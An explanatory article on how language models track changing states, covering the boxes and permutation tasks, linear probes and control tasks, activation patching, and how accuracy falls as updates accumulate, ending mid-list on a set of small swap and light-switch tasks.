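# How Language Models Lose Track of Changing States: Update Chains, Entities, Model Size and Chain-of-Thought

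## What state tracking is and how it is tested

State tracking means working out what is true of a situation after a series of changes described in a text. A cook following a recipe tracks the ingredients, and a programmer reading code tracks the values of variables. Language models, which generate text by predicting one word after another, need the same ability to handle such texts, and their answers usually get worse as the changes accumulate.

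*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with seven boxes that is small enough to solve by hand. At the start, Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 a peach, Box 2 a clock and a jar, Box 3 a television, Box 4 a brain, Box 5 a book and Box 6 a pin. Three instructions follow: put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2, and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The model then has to complete a sentence about what Box 1 contains.

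| | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Boxes 3–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | apple | peach | clock, jar | television, brain, book, pin |
| After the put | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar | no change |
| After the remove | apple | peach, watch | clock | no change |
| After the move | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock | no change |

The correct answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. Each row of the table is a *state*, meaning what is true of the boxes and objects at a given point in the text. An *update* is an event or instruction that leads from one row to the next; many papers call this a "state-changing operation". The *global state* is the contents of all seven boxes, and the *local state* is the contents of the one box the question is about. A *distractor* is any object, statement or update in the text that is irrelevant to the question. For example, the removal of the jar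 is a distractor in a question about Box 1 but is needed to answer a question about Box 2.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, define the problem in much the same way, as finding the state of a world after a sequence of updates given in a text. Their simplest case is a single light switch, where each update either flips the switch or leaves it alone. The order of the flips doesn't matter, only whether their number is odd or even. Order does matter with the boxes, because an apple moved to Box 1 and then to Box 4 ends up in a different place from an apple moved to Box 4 first.

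### How a transformer processes the text

Most of the models in this field are decoder-only transformers, the architecture that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as standard for OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Such a model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a fixed stack of *layers* (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model).

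Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feedforward network, which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It may have a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Information that a layer writes there persists unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove information, apparently to free up space.

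An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position *i* as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the residual stream at position *j* as it leaves the layer below. The weight *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of position *i*'s attention that goes to position *j*, and these shares add up to 1. The learned matrix *W<sub>OV</sub>* determines what the head copies and in what form it arrives. The important part for state tracking is the range of the sum. It stops at *i*, so a position receives information from itself and from earlier positions, and never from later ones. Attention is also the only route between positions in a standard transformer, as *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data flow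 through applications built on language models, points out. (Some hybrid models replace part of the attention with state-space layers, which process a sequence more like a recurrent network and carry information forward too.)

A question therefore cannot affect how the model processes the sentences before it. The vectors at the words about the jar are identical whether the text then asks about Box 1, Box 2 or nothing. A model could answer correctly either by keeping the global state up to date as it reads, or by leaving the updates uncombined until the question names a box and then assembling only the local state.

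A model that assembles the state at the end has a limited number of steps in which to do it. Each layer's vectors depend only on vectors from the layers below, so a single pass can't contain a chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers. If the model writes intermediate text before its answer, each new token goes through all the layers again, which is one reason such text can help.

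### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced the boxes task in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, and most later work on pretrained models uses it or a variant. Each scenario has seven boxes, which hold at most three objects each and start with about two on average. The objects come from a list of 100 nouns for things that could plausibly fit in a box. A program randomly draws an initial state and twelve valid operations, then turns them into English with fixed templates. Each scenario includes a question about the contents of every box before the first operation and after each one, for a total of 7 × 13 = 91 questions. Kim and Schuster sampled 2,200 scenarios.

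An answer is correct only if it lists every object in the box and no others, in any order. An answer that leaves the apple out of Box 1 scores zero, the same as the answer "the television".

Several design choices are meant to block shortcuts. The task puts objects in numbered boxes because nothing in ordinary text suggests which box a brain should be in. With a recipe, a model might guess that the eggs end up in a bowl without following the steps, because they often do in ordinary text. The task has no instruction to empty a box, because that instruction alone would reveal the final state. Kim and Schuster also made sure that no test scenario shared its pattern of object counts across the boxes with any scenario in the demonstrations or training data, so that a model could not fill new nouns into a remembered template.

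The basic version still allows a shortcut because each update names the objects it affects. A model can partly succeed by collecting the nouns near the box's name. Kim and Schuster's baseline does roughly this, drawing up to three objects at random from the clauses that mention the box. It is much harder to beat than a guess among all the objects in the text. They also built two variants that depend more on context. In one, an instruction may move "the contents" of a box without listing them, so its effect depends on what the box held at that moment. In the other, the world may contain a big brain and a small brain, and an instruction mentions just "the brain" when the box holds only one of them.

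It is debatable how far the results apply to ordinary reading. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that moving objects between abstract locations is fundamentally different from the implicit updating that a story requires, and reports that language models perform much better on narratives than earlier work with boxes had suggested. Kim and Schuster accept that most people could not hold seven boxes in memory, but they argue that a transformer has access to the whole text and so should be compared with a person who may reread it. Failure on the box task is therefore stronger evidence about how a model handles explicit, densely packed updates than about whether it can follow a novel.

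### Permutation composition

The other main family of tests uses permutations instead of boxes, and much less English. A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects, and the model has to give their order after a series of rearrangements. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write each permutation as a string of digits that gives the new position of the object in each place. With three objects, 213 moves the first object to position 2 and the second to position 1, and leaves the third where it is.

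Start with the order A B C and apply 213, then 132:

- 213 exchanges the first two objects, which gives B A C.
- 132 exchanges the last two, which gives B C A.

In the opposite order, 132 first gives A C B, and 213 then turns this into C A B. The same two updates give a different result, so a method that only counts how often each update occurs must fail. This is the main reason the task is popular. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) uses the task to check that findings from problems where order doesn't matter also hold for problems where it does.

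In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model receives a sequence of actions *a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>t</sub>* and predicts the state after each one. The state after action *t* is the product *a*<sub>0</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub>…*a<sub>t</sub>*, read from left to right. This product can represent either a single combined permutation or the resulting order of the objects. Three objects have 3! = 6 possible orders, and five have 120. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* assigns each permutation an arbitrary number as its token, so the model must learn from training what each token does.

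Permutation composition can also be expressed in plain sentences. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a document that lists a series of swaps (balls 1 and 3, then balls 3 and 5, and so on) and ends with a question about where ball 5 is. They show that chess moves, written as pairs of squares, can encode the same problem. Unlike the boxes task, permutation composition has a known mathematical structure and no initial description that remains correct for most of the objects. However, researchers generally have to train or fine-tune a model on it, so a result shows what a transformer can learn but is weaker evidence of what an off-the-shelf model does with English.

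### Which updates to count

An instruction in the boxes task changes at most two of the seven boxes. If puts, removes and moves are equally common, an instruction touches 4/3 boxes on average, and twelve instructions touch any given box about 12 × (4/3) / 7 ≈ 2.3 times. Most updates in a long scenario are therefore distractors for any one question. The opening example has three updates. Two touch Box 1, one touches Box 0, one touches Box 2 and none touches Boxes 3 to 6, counting the move once for each of its two boxes.

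If no update has touched a box, the model only has to copy the answer from the opening description. A model that ignored all three instructions would still get four of the seven boxes right. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports that Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, was right 97.93% of the time when no update had touched the box and 4.34% of the time when at least one had. Its overall accuracy of 28.67% mostly reflects the share of zero-update questions in the test, which was about a quarter, judging from the three figures.

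The same problem had already distorted an earlier result. Li, Nye and Andreas reported in 2021 that a classifier could recover the correct state of about 75% of entities from a model's internal vectors. One of their data sets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. Kim and Schuster reanalysed it and found that 62.7% of the beaker states were identical to the initial state. Many of the rest were empty beakers, whose state can be determined from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". Only 12.4% of cases required combining the initial state with later changes, and the classifier was right in 3.1% of those.

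The wording of a test can make copying even easier. In Kim and Schuster's original format, the description and the question both use the phrase "Box 1 contains", so a model can copy whatever followed that phrase the last time it appeared. Tang and colleagues put the object first ("The apple is in Box 1") to prevent this. A box involved in an operation also does not always require tracking, since an object may be put in and then taken out, leaving the contents as they were. Kim and Schuster therefore plot results for boxes whose contents differ from the initial state separately from those that match it.

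The total number of updates and the length of the text should be measured separately because each could lower accuracy for its own reasons. Suppose a model does well after three updates and badly after twelve. The queried box may have changed more times, but there are also more distractors, and the initial description is further from the question. Only a longer chain of changes to the queried box makes the updating itself harder. Experimenters can adjust this chain separately. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) raises the number of operations from 12 to 32 and also restricts the objects to half of the boxes, so that each object goes through more of the operations. In permutation composition, the distinction is less important when the model must report the whole order, since any update that moves something matters to the answer.

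### Three causes of a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers the opening question with the peach and the watch but omits the apple. The apple's location may be an *uncomputed state*, meaning the model never computed that the apple was in Box 1, although the text determines this. It may instead be a *lost state*, meaning the vectors at the sentence about the move represented the apple as being in Box 1, but this information can no longer be recovered at the end of the text, where the model needs it. The error may also be a *readout failure*, meaning the residual stream at the final token represents all three objects at a depth where later layers could use them, but the model still omits the apple.

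The wrong answer is the same in each case, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the cases. Distinguishing them requires measurements inside the model, using probes and activation patching. Probes are small classifiers that predict the state from the model's internal vectors. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another input to see whether the answer changes.

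## How to tell a lost state from a failed readout

To help explain why a model left the apple out of Box 1, researchers can use probes to look for evidence that its vectors contained the apple's new location. They can use interventions such as activation patching to test whether the later layers used what those vectors contained.

### Training and testing a linear probe

Take the question of whether the vector at the last token before the answer represents the apple as being in the box the text asks about. Building a probe for this takes four steps:

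1. Run the model on thousands of box scenarios and save the residual stream *h* at that token and at one chosen layer. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Label each vector 1 if the apple is in the queried box and 0 if it isn't. The program that generated the scenarios supplies the labels.
3. Fit a list of weights *w* and a number *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is close to 1 for the vectors labelled 1 and close to 0 for the others. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
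4. Test the probe on scenarios that had no part in step 3.

The probe is linear because its score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. The weights *w* define a direction, and the score depends on how far *h* extends along it. If there are more than two labels, such as the 120 orders of five objects, the probe computes one score per label and picks the highest.

Tang and colleagues train 100 such probes for the local state, one per object. They train another 100 for the global state, each of which predicts one of the seven boxes or "not present". They fit a separate set at every layer. They read the vectors at the word "the", just before the answer, because the other tokens they tried gave worse results.

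One box scenario yields 91 questions, so a random split would put nearly identical texts in the training and test sets. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, show how much this can matter in a study of wrong solutions to mathematics problems. When they split their data by solution, 97.6% of the test solutions shared a problem with a training solution. In their smaller model, the gap in the probe's miss rate between two kinds of failure was 8.5 percentage points with this split and 3.7 when they held out whole problems.

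### Why raw accuracy misleads

A box in the task holds at most three of 100 possible objects, so a probe that always answers "absent" scores at least 97%. Tang and colleagues therefore also report *non-trivial accuracy*, which counts only the objects that the text mentions. Two other standard measures are useful here: *precision*, the share of objects marked as present that are in the box, and *recall*, the share of objects in the box that the probe marks as present.

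The opening example mentions nine objects, and Box 1 ends up with three of them: the peach, the watch and the apple. Simple rules that track nothing would score as follows on Box 1:

| Rule | Accuracy, 100 objects | Non-trivial accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 97% | 67% | undefined | 0% |
| "Present" if the text mentions it | 94% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Copy the initial contents | 98% | 78% | 100% | 33% |

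Copying the initial contents gives the best accuracy in the table but misses both objects that the updates brought in. Non-trivial accuracy is a strong correction for the global probes, because "not present" is true of only one of the nine mentioned objects, the jar. It is a weaker correction for the local probes, because always answering "absent" would still score 89% on Box 3, which holds one of the nine. Recall on the objects that arrived through an update is a better measure of state tracking.

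### Control tasks

A probe may score well on all of these measures because it has learned to work out the answer itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if a representation preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They therefore also train probes on a *control task* with meaningless labels. For probes that predict each word's part of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. The language model can't have represented these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

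On vectors from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the second probe's high score on the random tags shows how much it can memorise. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Probe accuracy across layers is therefore uncertain evidence of where a model computes a state.

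*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to this control. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same tag, so the best possible probe for the control only memorises each word's tag. The objection is stronger for entity states, because the apple isn't always in the same box and a probe can't memorise its location from the word "apple". A useful control for states has to account for the shortcuts available in the actual task.

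*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in the text. Its probes predict whether patching in a vector from a model's chain-of-thought will recover the right answer. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

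High selectivity doesn't establish that a representation encodes an entity's state, because a linear probe may compute the state itself. Suppose a vector separately stores the facts that the text puts the watch into Box 1 and later removes it. The probe can subtract the second fact from the first to get the state, and a control with random labels won't reveal this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which is too strong for entity states. The light switch is a safer test. With two possible flips, the switch has changed if exactly one of them happened. If the vector only stores the flips separately, a linear probe can't compute the state, because no weighted sum with a single threshold can express "exactly one".

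### The first probing study of entity states

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, trained BART and T5 further to predict the next instruction in Alchemy, the data set about beakers, and then froze the weights. A linear probe predicted each beaker's final contents from the average of the vectors at the words that first describe that beaker. These vectors can contain information about later instructions only because both models have an encoder that reads the whole text in both directions.

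The probe recovered the contents of all the beakers at once in 7.6% of cases with BART and 14.3% with T5. On single beakers it scored about 75%, roughly 13 points above a baseline that assumes nothing has changed, while a probe on an untrained transformer scored 64.9%. Kim and Schuster's reanalysis found that little of the 13-point margin came from real tracking. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), which tests the models' own predictions instead of their vectors, also reports results contrary to the probe's.

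In an early intervention experiment from the same study, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts with the same opening description. The first text ended with an instruction that empties the first beaker, and the second text with one that empties the second beaker. They then replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker with those from the second text. A model that uses these vectors should treat both beakers as empty and stop generating instructions to pour from or drain either. After the replacement, 75.4% of T5's generated instructions were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the original texts. For BART, the share was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

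The vectors therefore influenced the output. But each text added only one instruction, so the experiment provides little evidence about chains of updates. Li, Nye and Andreas also leave open whether the models' errors come from errors in their internal states.

### Activation patching

In their later work on permutations, Li and colleagues use activation patching in its now standard form:

1. Choose a "clean" input *x* and a "corrupted" input *x*′ that differs in one place, such as the first permutation. Call the model's answers to them *ŷ* and *ŷ*′.
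2. Run the model on *x* and save its vectors.
3. Run it on *x*′, but replace the vector at one token and layer with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from *ŷ*′ towards *ŷ*.

For step 4, they first define the model's preference for the clean answer as a difference of log probabilities:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\cdot) = \log p(\hat{y} \mid \cdot) - \log p(\hat{y}' \mid \cdot)$$

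The *normalized logit difference* expresses the effect of the patch as a fraction of the full distance between the two runs:

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}(x';\, h \leftarrow h^{\mathrm{clean}}) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}{\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}$$

Suppose the preference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and the patch raises it from −4 to 2. The NLD is then 6/8 = 0.75. A value near 1 means the patched vector is enough to restore the clean answer even though the rest of the input is corrupted. A value near 0 means the patch made almost no difference. The value falls below 0 if the patch pushes the output further from the clean answer, and exceeds 1 if the patch raises the preference above its clean-run value.

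Useful information can still produce a low value if attention has already copied it to another token before the patched layer, or if several tokens carry it at once. Li and colleagues therefore patch every token up to a given position together and check at each layer how long this prefix has to be to restore the answer.

A high value is also ambiguous, because a patch copies everything in the vector. Patching the vector at the word "watch" could restore an answer about the watch before any layer has computed the watch's location. A stricter test is to patch between two texts that reach the same state through different updates. If the later layers use only the state, the answer should stay the same.

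### Null-space projection

Instead of replacing a vector, an experimenter can delete the part of it that the probe reads. With a single probe direction *w*, the new vector is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Now *w*·*h*′ = 0, so the probe gives the same score whatever the text said. The null space of *w* is the set of vectors whose dot product with *w* is 0. The model then continues from *h*′, and the experimenter checks whether its answers get worse.

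Two checks are necessary after deleting the direction a probe uses to read the state. First, a new probe trained on the resulting vectors should fail. If it succeeds, the direction it uses has to be deleted too. Second, deleting the same number of random directions should lower accuracy less, since any damage to a vector may lower accuracy. If only deleting the state's direction lowers accuracy, the model was using something along that direction. If the answers don't change, the model may not have used that direction, but it may also have had another copy of the state or rebuilt the state from earlier tokens in a later layer.

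### Reading the results on wrong answers

Average scores can't show why a model fails. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a probe recovers the correct state on 85. The probe must be right on at least 5 of the 20 questions the model missed, but it could be right on all 20. Readout failures might explain anything from a quarter of the errors to all of them. To narrow that range, researchers have to score the probe separately on the missed questions.

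The table shows which explanation each pattern on the wrong answers supports. "In time" means at a layer with enough layers after it to affect the answer.

| Probe at the updates | Probe at the final token, in time | Intervention | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct state not found | Correct state not found | Adding the correct state at the final token fixes the answer | Uncomputed state |
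| Correct state found | Correct state not found | Adding the correct state at the final token fixes the answer | Lost state |
| Either | Correct state found | Deleting the same direction spoils answers that were correct | Readout failure |
| Either | Correct state found | Deleting the same direction never changes an answer | Undecided: the model may not use what the probe reads |
| Correct state not found | A wrong state found, matching the answer | Replacing the wrong state changes the answer to match | Uncomputed state, with a working readout |

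In the example with the missing apple, the probe has to test for the apple specifically, because the model did include the peach and the watch. The layer where the probe finds the state also matters, both at the move instruction and at the final token. If the state appears at the move instruction only in the top layers, it may be too late for attention to carry it to the final token. In that case, the state would count as lost even though a probe finds it.

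The fourth row covers states that can be decoded but don't influence the answer, and such cases have been documented. However, the probe may have combined the updates itself, which would make a state the model never computed look like a failed readout.

Wrong answers tend to come from harder questions, so a fair comparison uses correct answers given after the same number of updates to the queried box. If the probe finds the state in 90% of those correct cases and 30% of the wrong ones, the difference suggests that the model often lost the state when it answered wrongly. If the probe finds the state in 30% of both, it works poorly on such questions.

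The choice of probe can reverse a diagnosis. Subhnil and colleagues sampled new continuations from intermediate steps of wrong solutions, then sorted the solutions by whether a correct answer remained reachable to the end or became practically unreachable partway through. They compared random pairs containing one recoverable and one unrecoverable solution from an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct scored the unrecoverable solution higher in 76% of pairs. A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, did so in 40%.

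Both probes read the same vectors, but they differed in design and training schedule as well as in labels, so the labels alone may not explain the reversal. In the 4-billion-parameter model, another probe was used to locate the step at which the solution became unrecoverable. In ten runs it never beat a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length. Probes for lost states need a similar baseline that uses only features of the text, such as the number of updates and the distance to the question.

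### When no tested probe finds the state

The first two rows of the table depend on a probe finding nothing, which is weak evidence by itself. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), cited by Subhnil and colleagues, covers short tasks such as naming a country's capital or the first letter of a word. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, added vectors steered the output even though three decoding methods had failed to find the answer.

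Nadaf averaged a model's vectors over 15 prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average over 15 prompts without any, and added the difference to the residual stream on new prompts. This steering often let the model do the task without examples. Nadaf looked for the answer first with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate vector, then with a version that has a correction for each layer, and finally with a probe with one hidden layer. The logit lens failed to recover the answer in 10 of the 72 combinations where steering worked, and the probe recovered it in five of those.

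The other five are weaker evidence than they appear. The decoders read runs without the added vector, and the vector seems to carry an instruction to do the task rather than an answer. In three of the five, the answer is an object's colour. There are so few colours that probes trained on scrambled labels had the right one among their top ten guesses at least 88% of the time, which leaves little room to detect a real signal. In one of these three, on the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the logit lens found the answer in 1.2% of cases before Nadaf added the vector and 91.8% after.

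The five recovered combinations are more relevant to state tracking. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the logit lens had the correct first letter among its top ten predictions in 8.1% of cases, while the probe did so in 91.2% (34.6% with scrambled labels). A researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that the letter wasn't represented in the model. A more flexible probe is less likely to miss a state that the model has computed, but more likely to compute the state itself.

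## How accuracy falls as updates accumulate

In 2023, Kim and Schuster were the first to plot accuracy against the number of updates in the boxes task. They counted only updates to the queried box and gave each model two worked examples before the test question. Their main comparison covered OpenAI's GPT-3 (davinci) and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), and two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, with 250 million and 3 billion parameters.

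Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guesses from nouns near the box's name on boxes whose contents had changed. Its accuracy fell as updates accumulated but was still above 25% after seven updates. Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description, so it did well on boxes that ended with their original contents and very badly on the rest. GPT-3 also mostly repeated the description, but less accurately as more updates followed. Accuracy can therefore fall with more updates even when a model isn't tracking the boxes' contents and is only getting worse at copying the description.

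GPT-3.5 did worse in the two context-dependent variants of the task ("the contents" and "the brain"), where its accuracy quickly approached the baseline. Changing the wording and objects between the worked examples and the test had much less effect, causing a small drop in accuracy after more than two updates. In 2024, Kim and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B did no better than the same baseline once any update had affected the box, and that Mistral 7B did no better than it after more than two updates.

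Training on the task can prevent a steep decline over seven updates. Kim and Schuster also trained T5 this way, and it became nearly perfect across the whole range. When its training texts had at most two operations, it still got more than 45% of the longer cases right, which beat the baseline, but it lost that advantage when the test also used different wording. T5's encoder reads the question together with the updates, which a decoder-only model can't do. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* reports that human accuracy on narratives also falls as the situation becomes more complex.

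### Newer models on the same task

In 2026, Tang and colleagues tested two open models from Meta, Llama-3.1-70B and CodeLlama-13B. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers by the number of updates to the queried box. "Text only" means the model continues the scenario without an instruction or examples.

| Prompt | Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
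| Two examples | Llama 70B | 91.3 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 67.4 | 57.3 |
| Two examples, all boxes | Llama 70B | 91.5 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 76.8 | 55.3 |
| Instruction only | Llama 70B | 75.2 | 42.0 | 60.3 | 39.2 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| Text only | Llama 70B | 28.8 | 56.3 | 26.5 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 49.7 | 26.4 |
| Two examples | CodeLlama 13B | 16.1 | 12.3 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
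| Two examples, all boxes | CodeLlama 13B | 20.4 | 37.6 | 12.3 | 23.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Instruction only | CodeLlama 13B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 9.7 | 17.2 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Text only | CodeLlama 13B | 5.1 | 23.1 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Text only, empty boxes excluded | CodeLlama 13B | 12.6 | 28.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 9.2 | 12.9 | 2.4 |

With two examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy falls from 91.3% after one update to 57.3% after seven. About half of that loss comes with the second update, and accuracy drops only about 6 points between the second and sixth. CodeLlama-13B stays below 40% with every prompt.

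The prompt affects accuracy as much as the number of updates does. After a single update, the same Llama model scores 28.8% when it only continues the text and 91.3% when the prompt includes two examples. A low score with one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model can't compute the state, because the prompt may not have made clear what kind of answer was expected.

Asking for the contents of all seven boxes at once improves CodeLlama's accuracy at every update count and Llama's at most of them. Kim and Schuster saw the same with the GPT models. This may be because the model can use what it has already written about the other boxes. Smaller models may also break the requested format, so Kim and colleagues forced their models' answers into that format before scoring them. Numerical precision could also affect accuracy, since Tang and colleagues ran Llama at 4 bits and CodeLlama at 8.

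### Why accuracy rises and falls between odd and even counts

In several rows of the table, accuracy rises and falls as updates accumulate. CodeLlama with text only scores 5.1% after one update, 23.1% after two and 5.0% after three, although two updates should be harder than one. The way Tang and colleagues built their data may explain this.

The number of objects in each box comes from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, with any zero raised to one, so about 74% of boxes start with one object. If each update adds or removes a single object, a box that started with one holds none or two after an odd number of updates, and one or three after an even number. Empty boxes therefore occur mainly after an odd number of updates.

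CodeLlama often fails to answer "nothing" for an empty box. If it always gets empty boxes wrong, the last two rows of the table imply that they make up about 60% of the questions after one update, 19% after two, 48% after three and 28% after four. These shares closely follow the zigzag.

Excluding the empty boxes reduces the zigzag but doesn't remove it. The scoring rule probably explains part of the remainder. After an odd number of updates, a non-empty box usually holds two objects, and the answer has to include both. In a separate test by Tang and colleagues with a single put instruction, the first object CodeLlama named was right about 91% of the time, but its whole answer was right only about 19% of the time. It tended to list either the new objects or the original ones, rarely both. In a similar test with one remove instruction, the figures were 84% and 32%, and the usual mistake was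 to list too many objects. An even number of updates can also return a box to its original contents, so that copying the description gives the right answer.

With an instruction but no examples, Llama's accuracy at first zigzags in the opposite direction: 75.2%, 42.0%, 60.3%, 39.2%. A model that readily answers "nothing" but struggles with longer lists would produce this pattern, though Tang and colleagues don't report Llama's accuracy on empty boxes separately. The pattern is weaker with two examples, but the drop from 91.3% to 73.7% may still be partly due to the questions changing from many empty boxes to few, and not only to the difficulty of a second update.

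The points for high update counts on such curves also need caution. Each instruction has only about a 19% chance of updating a given box, so after twelve instructions roughly 22% of boxes have had exactly one update and only about one in 400 has had seven. Unless the experimenters deliberately collect more of these cases, the points for high counts rest on few questions. They also come from longer texts on average, because a box needs at least seven instructions to be updated seven times.

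### The same chance of error at every update

The simplest model of decline assumes that a language model handles each update correctly with probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that no later update repairs an earlier error. The accuracy after *n* updates is then

$$A(n) = p^n$$

If a model handles each update correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting all *n* updates right is *pⁿ*. This chance falls to one half at *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is about 69 updates for *p* = 0.99 and about 693 for *p* = 0.999. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the chain that the model has even odds of completing correctly about ten times as long.

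Llama-3.1-70B with two examples provides a test. Its accuracy after one update gives *p* = 0.913.

| Updates | Predicted, % | Observed, % | Observed, relative to one update fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3 | 91.3 | |
| 2 | 83.4 | 73.7 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 76.1 | 72.0 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 69.5 | 65.5 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 57.9 | 67.4 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 52.9 | 57.3 | 0.85 |

The prediction is about 4 points off at seven updates, but it is almost 10 points too high at two updates and almost 10 too low at six. If the prediction were correct, every ratio in the last column would be close to 0.91. Accumulating errors on comparable questions can't explain the rise between four and five updates, so it must reflect a different mix of questions or chance.

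Unequal difficulty could explain why the curve flattens. If half of the questions carried no risk of error and the other half carried a 17.4% risk at each update, average accuracy would still be 91.3% after one update, but it would be 65.9% after six, much closer to the observed 67.4%. By then the model would get most of the risky half wrong, but the average would stay above 50% because it would still get the other half right.

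Even a good fit would be little evidence of the mechanism, because different mechanisms can give the same accuracy, *p<sup>n</sup>*. A language model might update the box's contents one step at a time and make a mistake with probability 1 − *p* at each step, or it might look up all the relevant instructions in parallel and miss each one with that probability.

### Gradual decline, cutoff and plateau

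A constant risk of error per update would produce a gradual decline like Llama's. But so could sudden collapses in accuracy on each type of question, if they happen at different numbers of updates and the results are averaged. Measuring accuracy separately for each type would show which explanation is right.

A sudden drop in accuracy, from near 100% to guessing within a few updates, suggests a limit on how many dependent steps the model can carry out. Transformers trained on permutations show this drop. If the model instead had an independent risk of error at each update, accuracy would fall more gradually, and a model that is nearly perfect on two updates should still be good at four.

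The meaning of a plateau in accuracy depends on its height. If accuracy levels off at chance, the model has lost track of the state or never tracked it. A plateau above chance may mean that some questions remain easy regardless of the number of updates, or that later updates overwrite earlier mistakes. If accuracy stays near 100%, the model has a method that works well at every length tested, though it may fail at greater lengths.

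The level of guessing therefore has to be known before anyone can interpret the curve. It is close to zero in the boxes task, where a correct answer is an exact list of objects. With *k* options and a random guess after any error, the formula becomes

$$A(n) = \frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)p^n$$

and with two options, a fall to 50% means complete failure.

### Swaps, moves and light switches

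Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested five models on three small tasks with a fixed set of answers:

- In HandSwap, three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing. Each update has two of them swap what they hold, and the question asks what one person has now.
- In LinearWorld, three people stand on a line and swap places. The question asks whether one person is to the left or right of another.
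- In Lights, five switches control the lights in three rooms. Each switch sets certain lights on or off, and the question asks about one room.

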